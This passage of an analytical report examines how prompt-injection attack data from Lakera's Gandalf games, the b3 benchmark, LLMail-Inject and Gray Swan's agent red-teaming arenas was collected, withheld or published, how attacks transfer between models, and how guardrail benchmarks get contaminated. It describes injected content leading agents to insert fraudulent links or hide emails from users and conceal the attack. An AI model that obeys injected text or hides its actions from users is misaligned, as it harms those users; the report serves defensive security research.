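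Both totals are higher than the number of different attacks. In the trial set, 18% of the rows are password guesses and many messages are exact repeats, so about 73% of the rows are distinct messages. Many of those are one player's small variations on a single idea. The share of distinct attacks is probably lower in the full collection, because a million people playing the same game will often think of the same attack.

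Privacy does not seem to be Lakera's main reason for keeping the rest, because removing personal information from the trial data was evidently manageable. Before releasing that data, Pfister and colleagues ran a program that searched for personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers. It flagged about 700 messages. After further checks, they found real personal information in only 33 and removed those messages. They did not search for people's names, because players often invent characters.

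Fear of misuse can't explain much of the withholding either, since the trial set contains successful attacks as well as failures. The remaining explanation is competitive advantage, which Lakera's own statements support. Its chief executive, David Haber, told Fortune that Gandalf was the company's one unique advantage in tracking threats. Lakera also gives its proprietary databases as a reason to choose Lakera Guard, and its lead investor called the data a "treasure trove". These statements are good evidence of motive but weak evidence of how much the data improves the guardrail. A company that has told customers its data is exclusive would weaken its sales pitch by publishing it, even if the product got no worse.

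### The b3 benchmark

A password game produces attacks on chatbots, but Lakera's customers increasingly use agents. So Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues built b3, a test for the language models inside agents, and described it in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025). Most of them worked at Lakera, and two were from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

They wrote scenarios for ten imaginary agents. Each scenario freezes the agent at the moment it passes the attacker's text to its language model, so a tester can examine the model without running a whole agent. In one scenario, a travel planner reads a malicious website designed to get a fraudulent link into the itinerary. Each scenario has three levels of defence: a basic set of instructions, a stricter set, and the basic set with the same model judging its own output.

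The researchers collected and selected the attacks as follows:

1. They invited 947 people to play a trial version of a new game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, and assigned each player one of seven models at random.
2. A program scored each attempt from 0 to 100, in most scenarios by how closely the model's output matched what the attacker wanted. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge, because players could have attacked the judge instead.
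3. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 scored above 75 and counted as successes.
4. The researchers sent every successful attack to all seven models again and averaged its scores.
5. They kept the seven best attacks for each level of each scenario, which made 210.

Grading a model takes 3,150 tests, with each scenario's 21 attacks run five times at each of the three levels. The model's vulnerability score is the average result, from 0 if no attack achieved anything to 1 if every attack fully succeeded.

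Bazinska and colleagues graded 34 models available in late 2025. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Most models were harder to attack when they reasoned before answering, but the smallest became easier to attack. Larger models were not clearly safer than smaller ones from the same family. Models that developers run on their own servers mostly did better than downloadable ones, but the comparison is unfair to downloadable models because a developer's service may include additional filters. The best downloadable model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34, better than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

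Players used only seven of the 34 models, so the attacks might have been unusually effective against those seven. The researchers checked for this by excluding each attack's result on the model it was first written for, and the ranking did not change.

Bazinska and colleagues withheld the 210 best attacks, saying this would limit misuse and make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. They released weaker attacks, and planned to contact the affected developers first so that the developers could fix their models. The paper does not specify an embargo period. The withheld attacks score 0.56 on average across the models, compared with 0.18 for the public ones.

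But Lakera held back much more than those 210 attacks. The public set has 630 rows, about 0.3% of the number of attacks players submitted. More than 183,000 of the unpublished attacks were failures, which would be of little use to an attacker. There is a reasonable case for withholding some of these, because players often submit many versions of one attack and a near miss may closely resemble one of the secret 210. That can hardly be true of all 183,000, though, and the paper does not explain why they are missing. Lakera may have withheld them for their commercial value, or the researchers may have thought a small set was enough for people who only wanted to run the test.

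The misuse argument is also weaker than it looks. Bazinska and colleagues defend publishing some attacks by arguing that each one is written for a single scenario and is hard to reuse elsewhere. When they had a language model adapt the attacks to ten new scenarios, the attacks became much less effective. If they are right, the same reasoning applies to the 210 strongest attacks, though a skilled attacker could still learn from them. The concern about developers tuning to the test is more convincing, because they could train on the exact attacks.

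The AI Security Institute hosts the code and all the scenarios, so anyone can test a model with the weak attacks in the public version or write new ones. Bazinska and colleagues repeated their ranking without any attack that had scored above 0.75 on any model, and most of the order stayed the same, although the quality of the attacks affected the ranking more than any other choice they tested. A developer choosing between two models can therefore use the weak attacks to learn roughly which is safer, but both will look safer than they are.

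### Check Point's purchase

In September 2025 Check Point, a large Israeli cybersecurity company, agreed to buy Lakera. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* reports that Lakera had about 70 employees and that Check Point had looked at more than 20 start-ups.

Check Point (2025) named "Gandalf's 80 million-plus adversarial patterns" among four strengths of Lakera's platform. Another was a detection rate above 98% with false alarms below 0.5%, but the announcement does not identify the test behind these figures or link them to the size of the collection. The reported price does not show how much the data was worth either, because Check Point was also buying staff, customers and two products.

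Lakera last updated the b3 set in November 2025, seven weeks after the announcement. By August 2026 it had added nothing more, though the older datasets were still available. This could be a change of policy under the new owner. It could also be a normal gap, because Lakera's large releases came from a conference and a research paper, and it may not have had another conference or paper to release data with.

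By November 2026, Check Point's *Evaluation Datasets* recommended six public datasets to customers who wanted to test its guardrail, none of them from Lakera. Leaving out Lakera's data makes sense if the guardrail has already been trained on it. But Lakera has said that its database includes open-source data, so customers cannot be sure that the recommended datasets are new to the guardrail either. Lakera also has a secret test, PINT, for comparing detectors. By using open-source data, Lakera has benefited from other people's decisions to publish.

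### Pangea's findings without the data

Pangea, another company that sells guardrails, ran a similar game in March 2025 with $10,000 in prizes. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that more than 800 players sent 329,937 messages in 239,742 attempts to extract secret phrases in three virtual rooms. Each attempt was one conversation with the chatbot. The first room relied on instructions to the model, the second added filters on messages and replies, and the third added software that detects prompt injection. The average success rate per level fell from 7% in the first room to 0.2% in the second and 0.003% in the third.

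Pangea published these results along with a description of the attack types and several examples, including the only attack that got through the third room. It does not appear to have published the data. *Pangea Unveils Definitive Study on GenAI Vulnerabilities* (Gamble, 2025) refers to a "comprehensive dataset" but links only to the report.

Lakera released large numbers of ordinary attempts and kept its strongest attacks on agents secret. Pangea printed its most successful attack but withheld most of its attempts, so readers cannot check its main conclusion that each added layer of defence cut successes by more than a factor of ten. An independent check would be valuable because Pangea sells the kind of software it put in the third room. Outsiders would want to know, for example, whether the same players tried all three rooms equally hard and how many harmless messages the filters would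 have blocked. They can investigate such questions in Lakera's trial, which assigned its conditions at random and came with harmless prompts.

### How long the advantage lasts

Other companies can evidently collect this kind of data. Pangea obtained about 330,000 messages in a month, more than either of Lakera's two large public sets contains. A third team's month-long game drew nearly 300,000 messages from a few hundred players, according to BSidesKC's *The Silver Key* (2026). Pangea's prizes came to about 3 cents per message, compared with 15 cents per attempt in the Gray Swan competition. At 3 cents each, 80 million messages would cost $2.4 million in prizes.

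That figure understates the difficulty of catching up. It leaves out staff and computing costs, and a rival could not run Pangea's game 240 times because it would run out of interested players. Gandalf benefited from being early and becoming famous. Still, a competitor may not need 80 million messages. Most attempts fail and many are near-copies, so Lakera probably learned much less from the second 40 million than from the first.

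Lakera's work on b3 is better evidence about the value of the old collection. The company already had tens of millions of attacks when it decided to test agents, yet it built a new game and recruited new players. Bazinska and colleagues explain that fixed datasets miss the context of an attack and do not adapt to the system being tested. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that extracting passwords is a narrow task and that their results may not apply to other applications. Old password attacks may still help train a general filter, but they could not replace new attacks on agents.

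The game and its players are probably Lakera's more durable asset. If Lakera's totals from 2023 and 2025 are comparable, its collection grew by about 70,000 entries a day, so everything it has published equals roughly nine days of growth. A rival that downloads the trial data gets attacks on three OpenAI models from 2024, while Lakera keeps receiving new attacks. This advantage lasts only while people keep playing and Lakera keeps adapting the game to new uses of AI.

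Lakera should therefore lose little by releasing old attacks, and it could publish data from the main game after a year or two without helping its competitors much. It is less clear how much this would help other defenders. Lakera's page listed about 1,080 recent downloads for the 1,000-row sample and 99 for the 339,000-row trial set. Automated tests can inflate such counts, and one serious user may matter more than a hundred casual ones. But the difference suggests that many people want a small, convenient set of attacks, and releasing millions more rows would not meet that need.

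## Two attack competitions: one dataset fully public, one mostly withheld

Lakera owns the game that produces its attacks, so it can decide alone what to publish. A competition also involves sponsors, who help pay for the attacks, and entrants, who agree to terms before they begin. Two recent competitions each collected more than 200,000 indirect prompt injections. The organisers of LLMail-Inject published all of theirs, while Gray Swan published 95 from its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

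### LLMail-Inject and earlier open datasets

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a challenge that Microsoft and academic researchers opened in December 2024. Each participant played an attacker who could email the user of an imaginary AI email assistant. The user then asked the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent messages. The attacker won if the assistant sent an email the user had not asked for.

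The challenge's 40 levels combined two language models (GPT-4o mini and Phi-3) with several defences and several ways of choosing which emails the model would read. For each attack, the organisers separately recorded whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the email got past the defence, whether the model tried to send a message, and whether that message had the right recipient and text. Researchers can therefore tell whether a detector caught a failed attack or the model ignored it.

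Participants could not read the model's replies. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the grand prize winner regretted this because a real attacker would practise on their own account first. Microsoft agreed, but said the challenge had shown that attackers do not always need to see the output.

The 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks. The organisers published all of them, and the challenge's code, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the material. Staff of the security vendor Trend Micro took second place and said their experience building injection detectors had helped them early on. Trend Micro and its rivals can now train guardrails on the full set of attacks, including those Trend Micro's staff wrote.

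The organisers released everything mainly because researchers had seldom tested defences against people who adapt their attacks to the defence. A record of hundreds of people adapting their attacks, including failed attempts, shows how attackers respond when a defence blocks them. The organisers also hoped the dataset would help researchers find a structural way to separate instructions from data.

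They conceded that full release carries some risk. The risk is probably small, because each attack tries to make one imaginary assistant perform one action, and an attacker would have to rewrite it for a real product. Microsoft also gave up little commercially, because the guardrail it sells does not depend on exclusive attack data in the way Lakera tells customers its own product does.

LLMail-Inject followed several other open releases. HackAPrompt was a 2023 competition in which people tried to make models ignore their instructions. Its results are still on Hugging Face, along with a second set of 16,900 rows last updated in July 2025. Tensor Trust was an online game whose players wrote defences for their own accounts and attacks on other people's.

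In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams wrote defences to protect a secret and then attacked each other's. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, both the rules and the chat window warned entrants that the organisers might publish their conversations. The organisers then released the chats and defences under the MIT licence. This was simple because they had asked for consent at the start, whereas an organiser who has promised entrants confidentiality cannot easily publish their conversations later.

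### How a public attack fares against newer models

One worry about full release is that published attacks will work on future models. Evidence on this comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Reflection tested its own model, Beam, and ten others with the same message, which impersonates the user and comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that has been public since 2024.

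Eight of the 11 models carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1% of cases or fewer. The other three did so in 17.9%, 32.5% and 43.4%. An attack more than two years old therefore rarely works against most of these models but is still dangerous to a few. Adding a short set of instructions about untrusted text cut the two highest rates to 5.2% and 1.1%, so developers or users of the more vulnerable models had a simple remedy. Reflection could measure the effect of those instructions because the attack was public.

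These low rates do not show that the models are secure. Beam was among the eight, but Gray Swan's automated attacker, which keeps trying new approaches, still succeeded against it in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry. A developer can defend against a public attack without becoming much safer from a person who writes a new one. This is one reason Gray Swan keeps its own collection mostly private.

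### Gray Swan's first agent competition

Gray Swan ran a larger competition in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions that used indirect injection, compared with 5.7% of those that used direct attacks, which are typed by the user.

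The researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming). Their statements about its release are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, they write of releasing the benchmark, and in the introduction they promise to publish the test cases alongside a private leaderboard. Later, they say only that Gray Swan will maintain ART as a private leaderboard, where the company scores models without showing anyone the attacks.

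Zou and colleagues also found early evidence that attacks which beat a robust model tend to beat weaker ones too, and that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the share of attacks that work on other models at 15% to 50%.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan published the results of its next competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in March 2026. In this contest, introduced earlier, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The model used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. For example, an attacker might try to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

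In almost every scenario, an attack counted only if the model also concealed it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

These rates are not comparable with results from LLMail-Inject. Gray Swan's participants could see the whole conversation, the action they had to provoke and the model's response. Gray Swan also asked companies to turn off any filters around their models, whereas LLMail-Inject tested such defences directly. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to an attacker with a single turn.

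The two datasets suit different defenders. LLMail-Inject gives guardrail developers a large labelled set that includes attempts to evade detectors, but it covers only one kind of assistant and two small models from 2024. The Arena data covers coding and computer use, with the leading models of late 2025, but most of the public can't access it.

### Who receives the Arena attacks

Dziemian and colleagues divide the data into three tiers:

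- The public gets the test kit, which contains the scenarios and the judging system, and 95 successful attacks. Gray Swan will also run the full benchmark for others on request.
- Each partner lab gets all the attack data on its own models and on the open-weight models.
- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, get everything.

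All 95 public attacks worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and none transferred to a closed model. Dziemian (2026) explains in a company blog post, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that this made the attacks "safe to publish without compromising proprietary systems".

They are 3.5% of the 2,679 attacks in the benchmark and 1.1% of all 8,648 successes. The benchmark's breakdown by model also makes it possible to estimate what each lab receives. The four open-weight models account for 957 attacks, which every partner lab gets.

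| Recipient | Benchmark attacks on its own closed models | Total it receives | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | – | 95 | 3.5% |
| Meta | none in the contest | 957 | 36% |
| OpenAI | 272 | 1,229 | 46% |
| Anthropic | 337 | 1,294 | 48% |
| Amazon | 587 | 1,544 | 58% |
| UK and US institutes | – | 2,679 | 100% |

These shares are only a rough guide to the full data, because the benchmark includes at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They still show that the rule gives the most data to companies whose models did badly. Amazon receives more than Anthropic because participants found more attacks on Amazon's models.

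Some developers seem to receive nothing beyond the public tier. Dziemian and colleagues do not name the three Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, among their partners, although the American labs receive the attacks on all three companies' models. Dziemian and colleagues do not name Google either, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists Google DeepMind among the companies that helped build the Arena, so Google may have been an unnamed partner or joined for a later round.

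The public tier is also unrepresentative, because Gray Swan chose its 95 attacks for having failed against every closed model. A guardrail trained on them would learn from some of the least widely effective attacks in the collection. The remaining risk from publishing them falls on people who run Qwen3 VL or a similar model, since Alibaba cannot update copies that users have already downloaded.

The UK and US institutes can check Gray Swan's results, which is valuable because nobody else can, but they do not make up for the withheld data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that CAISI will use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own security measurements. Neither use would give a smaller developer any attacks to train on.

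### What the transfer experiments found

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues sent the 2,679 benchmark attacks to all 13 models and to two others that had not been in the contest. They left out the computer-use attacks for models that cannot read images. Qwen3 VL was the most vulnerable, with 53% of the attacks succeeding, followed by Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust at 2.5%.

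Those overall rates average over large differences between attacks. Participants first found only 44 of the 2,679 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, because they rarely beat it, and 344 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The next table groups the attacks by the model on which they were first found.

| Source of the attacks | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
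| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks thus transfer well from strong models to weak ones but poorly in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that a participant who beats the hardest model has probably written a better attack, which should also work on easier models.

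In the transfer experiment, the researchers ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed even on the model they had originally beaten. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are based on only 44 attacks. During the contest, participants could also adapt an approach that had worked on one model for use on another, so some of the apparent transfer may reflect attacks already refined on several models.

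A few attacks were unusually general. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical ones, all written by one participant, that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### What a lab misses by seeing only its own attacks

The second table can be used to estimate how many relevant attacks a lab does not receive. OpenAI gets the attacks on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight models, but not those on Claude or Grok. At least 44% of the 44 Claude Opus attacks also work on GPT-5 (about 19), as do at least 12% of the 150 Claude Sonnet attacks (18) and more than 10% of the 182 Grok attacks (at least 18). OpenAI therefore lacks at least 55 attacks that worked on GPT-5 when Gray Swan tested them. By comparison, the benchmark contains 163 attacks that participants found on GPT-5 directly.

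The same calculation gives at least 55 for GPT-5.1. The true numbers are higher because the calculation leaves out the attacks on Claude Haiku, Gemini and Nova. The full competition data contains more than three times as many successes as the benchmark, so the number of missing attacks there is probably even higher.

Anthropic doesn't receive every attack either, but it misses fewer that work on its best model. The 454 attacks on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeed on Claude Opus 4.5 between 1% and 5% of the time, which is equivalent to roughly 5 to 23 attacks. More than 45 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a similar number on Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule therefore does the least harm to the lab with the most robust model. Only Anthropic receives the attacks on Claude, which are the most likely to work on every model.

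Whether this weakens OpenAI's defences depends on how much the missing attacks differ from those it already has. Participants reused approaches across models, so a missing attack could plausibly be a reworded version of one OpenAI received, and training on the received version may block both. Zou and colleagues also found that one company's models share weaknesses, which suggests that a lab's own data is the most useful it could have. But an attack that beat Claude Opus 4.5 got past training that defeated 99.5% of attempts, and OpenAI's set may contain nothing like it. Dziemian and colleagues did not train any models on the different tiers, so their results cannot settle the question.

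Gray Swan could easily reduce the loss. It has already tested every benchmark attack on every model, so it knows which attacks on Claude also work on GPT-5 and could give OpenAI only those. The paper doesn't say whether Gray Swan does this. Anthropic would be the obvious one to object, because OpenAI would then hold working attacks on a competitor's product.

### The case for withholding

Gray Swan says it withholds most of the data to prevent misuse and to keep its tests from going stale. The transfer figures support the concern about misuse for some of the attacks. Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5, but a successful attack worked at least half the time when the researchers sent it again. Publishing such attacks would give an unskilled person a method that few people could find. The risk is even clearer for the 63 nearly identical attacks, because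 publishing them would give one participant's discovery to everyone.

The argument for withholding attacks is weaker for the more vulnerable models. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro about once in every 12 attempts, so a published attack would save much less effort. Successes on every model also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so a persistent attacker could find new attacks without Gray Swan's data. The researchers have already published their 27 strategies, with a shortened example of each.

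The tiers only partly protect the test from going stale, though Dziemian says that the held-out portion "preserves benchmark integrity". OpenAI can train on 46% of the benchmark, including all the attacks that participants found on its own models, and Amazon can train on 58%. If Gray Swan tested new models from both companies on the same 2,679 attacks, the comparison would be unfair because each company would have seen a different part of the test. Gray Swan addresses this by holding regular competitions with new scenarios and models, which solves the problem better than secrecy does and weakens the reason for keeping an old round secret.

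### Who paid, and what Gray Swan sells

The UK institute and several AI labs sponsored the Arena. Dziemian and colleagues report that Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and that Meta helped to develop the scenarios. Anthropic's models were the most robust, but there is no sign that its involvement caused this. Participants saw random names instead of the models' real ones, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. But the sponsoring labs also had the most to lose from a full release, since the withheld attacks work on their products. They benefit from a tier that gives each lab its own data and keeps that data from rivals.

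Gray Swan has a commercial interest in withholding the attacks. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists a testing product called Shade and a protection product called Cygnal, announces that the company has raised $40 million, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Reflection, which paid Gray Swan to test Beam, says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that the models behind Shade learn partly from attack techniques used in the Arena. Publishing all the attacks would help competitors build a similar product. Gray Swan does not mention this among its reasons for withholding them.

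So the Arena's data reaches some other developers indirectly, if they pay. Reflection used Gray Swan data to train Beam to refuse jailbreaks and resist prompt injection, then had Gray Swan test it. The training probably made Beam safer, but the test was less independent than one from a company that had supplied no training data.

Entrants may not have expected their work to have commercial uses. On *Agent Red Teaming*, its web page for the 2025 competition, Gray Swan told them that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks". Shade attacks models instead of defending them, so training it on Arena techniques does not break that promise, but an entrant could easily have read the promise as ruling out any use in Gray Swan's products.

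### Later rounds

Gray Swan planned to repeat the Arena every quarter and has done so more often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in late 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. In October 2026 Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge with leading AI labs, its largest prize pool so far. Reflection says it is co-sponsoring a three-week contest on prompt injection against agent software already in use, which is probably the same event.

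Neither Reflection's report nor Gray Swan's summary of the new challenge gives release terms for these later rounds. The March 2026 tiers appear to be the latest that Gray Swan has set out.

Gray Swan has so many newer rounds to test with that it could publish the first one without losing a current benchmark. The remaining objection would be misuse, and the transfer results give some idea of how large that risk is. About 430 of the benchmark attacks, or 16%, worked against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models that had not been in the contest. That is far fewer than worked against its predecessor, but enough to justify waiting longer than one model generation before publishing.

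If the attacks were published after a longer wait, they would mainly endanger people who use weakly defended models, such as those the old AgentDojo message still works on. The developers of these models would also gain the most from seeing the attacks, but those who are neither partners nor customers of Gray Swan now get only the 95 public ones. A sensible compromise would be to offer these developers the old attacks privately, then publish them once the developers have had time to train on them. People who keep using a model they downloaded earlier would remain unprotected, so Gray Swan might still withhold the few attacks that work almost everywhere.

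## Secret test sets and benchmark contamination

Lakera and Gray Swan both withhold attacks partly because a published attack set soon becomes a poor test. Test items, or close copies of them, get into a system's training data and inflate its score, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination.

### How attacks leak into training data

The simplest kind of leak is an exact copy. People merge public attack datasets and republish them under new names, so a developer can train on a test without knowing it. For example, *SoK* (2025) presents 445,752 jailbreak prompts collected from 48 sources. Another public dataset, with 535,000 rows, is a repackaged version of HackAPrompt, so a developer who excludes HackAPrompt by name may still train on it.

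Filtering doesn't always catch these copies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guardrail whose developers audited its training data after training. They found that 21.3% of the prompts in one test, Aegis-2.0, overlapped with the training data, although they had compared new data against that test while collecting it. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian prompt-injection test, because they had used the test's source as training data.

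Near copies are harder to find than exact ones because developers usually search for long sequences of words that appear in both the test and the training data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports no shared sequences of ten words or more between a guardrail's training data and two tests of agents. That is good evidence against exact copying, but a paraphrased attack would pass this check. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro developers acknowledge that their audit would miss a translated attack.

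A developer can also tune a product to a test without training on it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same held-out test as a separate form of contamination, because the developer learns something about the test from each result. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a guardrail, each of which would catch 60% of attacks in the long run. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will score about 66% on a test of 200 attacks by luck alone, and about 62% on a test of 3,000. Keeping the attacks secret does not prevent this tuning unless the test's owner also limits how often each developer may take the test.

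### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of attacks it has seen in training and 60% of new ones. If a share *q* of the test set has leaked into its training data, it scores 95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) percent. If half has leaked, it scores 77.5% but still catches only 60% of the new attacks its customers will face.

The leak can also reverse a ranking. A rival guardrail that has seen none of the test and catches 70% of new attacks scores 70%, but it looks worse than the first once more than 29% of the test has leaked. An overlap of 27.1%, as in the Russian test, would raise the first guardrail's score to 69.5% and hide nearly all of the rival's lead.

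A tester who knows which items have leaked can remove them and recalculate the score. But finding them requires both the test and the training data, and usually no one has both, because vendors keep their training data private and owners of secret tests don't share them.

### HiddenLayer's review of public datasets

Public datasets have other faults that would make them poor tests even if nobody had trained on them. In its May 2025 review, HiddenLayer examined 12 datasets, recommended four and advised against six. The reviewers help develop the prompt-injection detector that HiddenLayer sells, so they benefit if customers distrust free tests. But the datasets are public, so anyone can check the reviewers' complaints.

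The reviewers first criticise the labels. Some datasets label a plain request for toxic or politically biased text as an attack, even when the writer doesn't try to get around a safeguard. In another large dataset, many of the prompts labelled harmless are not clearly harmless. A detector that judges such prompts correctly is marked wrong.

The reviewers also complain that many datasets come from contests in which everyone has the same goal. On HackAPrompt, for example, a detector could score well just by recognising the one phrase that many entrants tried to make a model print. The reviewers reject Lakera's Mosscap data because the players were all trying to get a password and often repeated themselves.

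To test their opinions, the reviewers sent samples from four datasets to three language models. The models refused HackAPrompt prompts much less often than prompts from two of the recommended datasets, which the reviewers took as a sign that the HackAPrompt attacks were weak. This is not strong evidence because, as the reviewers point out, a model also doesn't refuse when an attack succeeds. They are also inconsistent in criticising HackAPrompt for having no labels, since two of the four datasets they recommend have none either.

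### Testing classifiers on a dataset left out

A classifier can get a misleadingly high score even when none of the test has leaked, if the test comes from the same source as the training data. In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) combined attacks from the HackAPrompt contest with harmless sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. They replaced HackAPrompt's target phrase with random characters, then used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. But a classifier could still do well on that test by learning to tell contest entries from Wikipedia sentences.

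In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, measured how much this matters using 18 public datasets. The datasets contain 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and include LLMail-Inject, Mosscap and ordinary business email from Enron. Fomin's classifiers take as input a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, and learn which patterns accompany an attack.

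Fomin tested the classifiers in two ways. In the usual method, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. In the "leave-one-dataset-out" method, the classifier is trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one. For the second method, Fomin merged two similar datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. For a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 with the usual method to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

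Six of the datasets came with an official test portion, so accuracy can be compared on each. The two columns use different samples from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
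| Enron (harmless email) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (attacks and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Fomin attributes the gap to classifiers learning to recognise datasets as well as attacks. A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these is enough to label a prompt correctly. This cannot explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and none closed the gap.

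### Contamination or failure to generalise?

To separate the two problems, a tester needs three scores for the classifier: on attacks in its training data, on new attacks from the same source, and on attacks from a different source. The difference between the first and second scores measures contamination, and the difference between the second and third measures how badly the classifier generalises to other sources.

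Fomin's comparison is mainly between the second and third. A search for duplicates found no attack in more than one dataset, so the classifiers had not already seen exact copies of the attacks in the held-out dataset. Their low scores therefore show a real failure to generalise. However, the search did not cover near copies within a dataset. Mosscap's players often repeated themselves, so contamination probably accounts for some of the 20-point gap there.

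*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a similar fall with a different design. The detector scored 100% on test prompts the researchers chose at random from the training pool, and 75.5% on a test made up mostly of three types of attack they had kept out of training. In the random test, 70.1% of the prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, so near copies probably helped, although the detector also got the other 29.9% right. The two tests differ in both near copies and types of attack, so either could have caused the 24.5-point fall.

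Other researchers have attributed low scores to contamination too readily. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a public detector from the company ProtectAI scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on a newer one, JBB-Behaviors. It concludes that the detector had memorised attacks. But the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests for harmful content, with no jailbreak or injection. Fomin found that the same detector caught 0% of plain harmful requests but 73.6% of jailbreaks in other datasets. The detector is designed to detect injections, so its zero reflects the choice of test more than memorisation.

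*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers ten guardrail models from seven organisations and reports a 57.2% fall in performance on newly written prompts. The researchers suggest contamination as a possible cause. New prompts may also be harder or of a different type, so a fair comparison would need new attacks that match the published ones in type and difficulty.

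Keeping a test set secret prevents contamination, but the test can still resemble one vendor's training data more than another's.

### Lakera's PINT

Lakera created its Prompt Injection Test, or PINT, to compare products that detect injections. The first version has 3,007 English inputs in five categories:

- attacks from public datasets
- attacks from Lakera's own database
- harmless text that resembles an attack
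- real users' messages to chatbots
- public documents, some of them long

Lakera publishes the code for running the test, so anyone can use it with their own data, but withholds the 3,007 inputs to stop developers from training on them. Researchers can contact Lakera to ask for the data, and vendors can do so to ask for a score or contribute attacks. Lakera promises never to train its own product, Lakera Guard, directly on any of the inputs.

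In its webinar announcement, *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, Lakera calls the test "neutral" and says it doesn't rely on known public datasets. But the first of the test's five categories consists of attacks from public datasets, and the second includes some attacks from Lakera's published 1,000-row Gandalf sample. Rival vendors may well have trained on these attacks, and they can't remove the PINT inputs from their training data because they don't know which ones Lakera chose. Contamination could therefore raise rivals' scores on part of the test.

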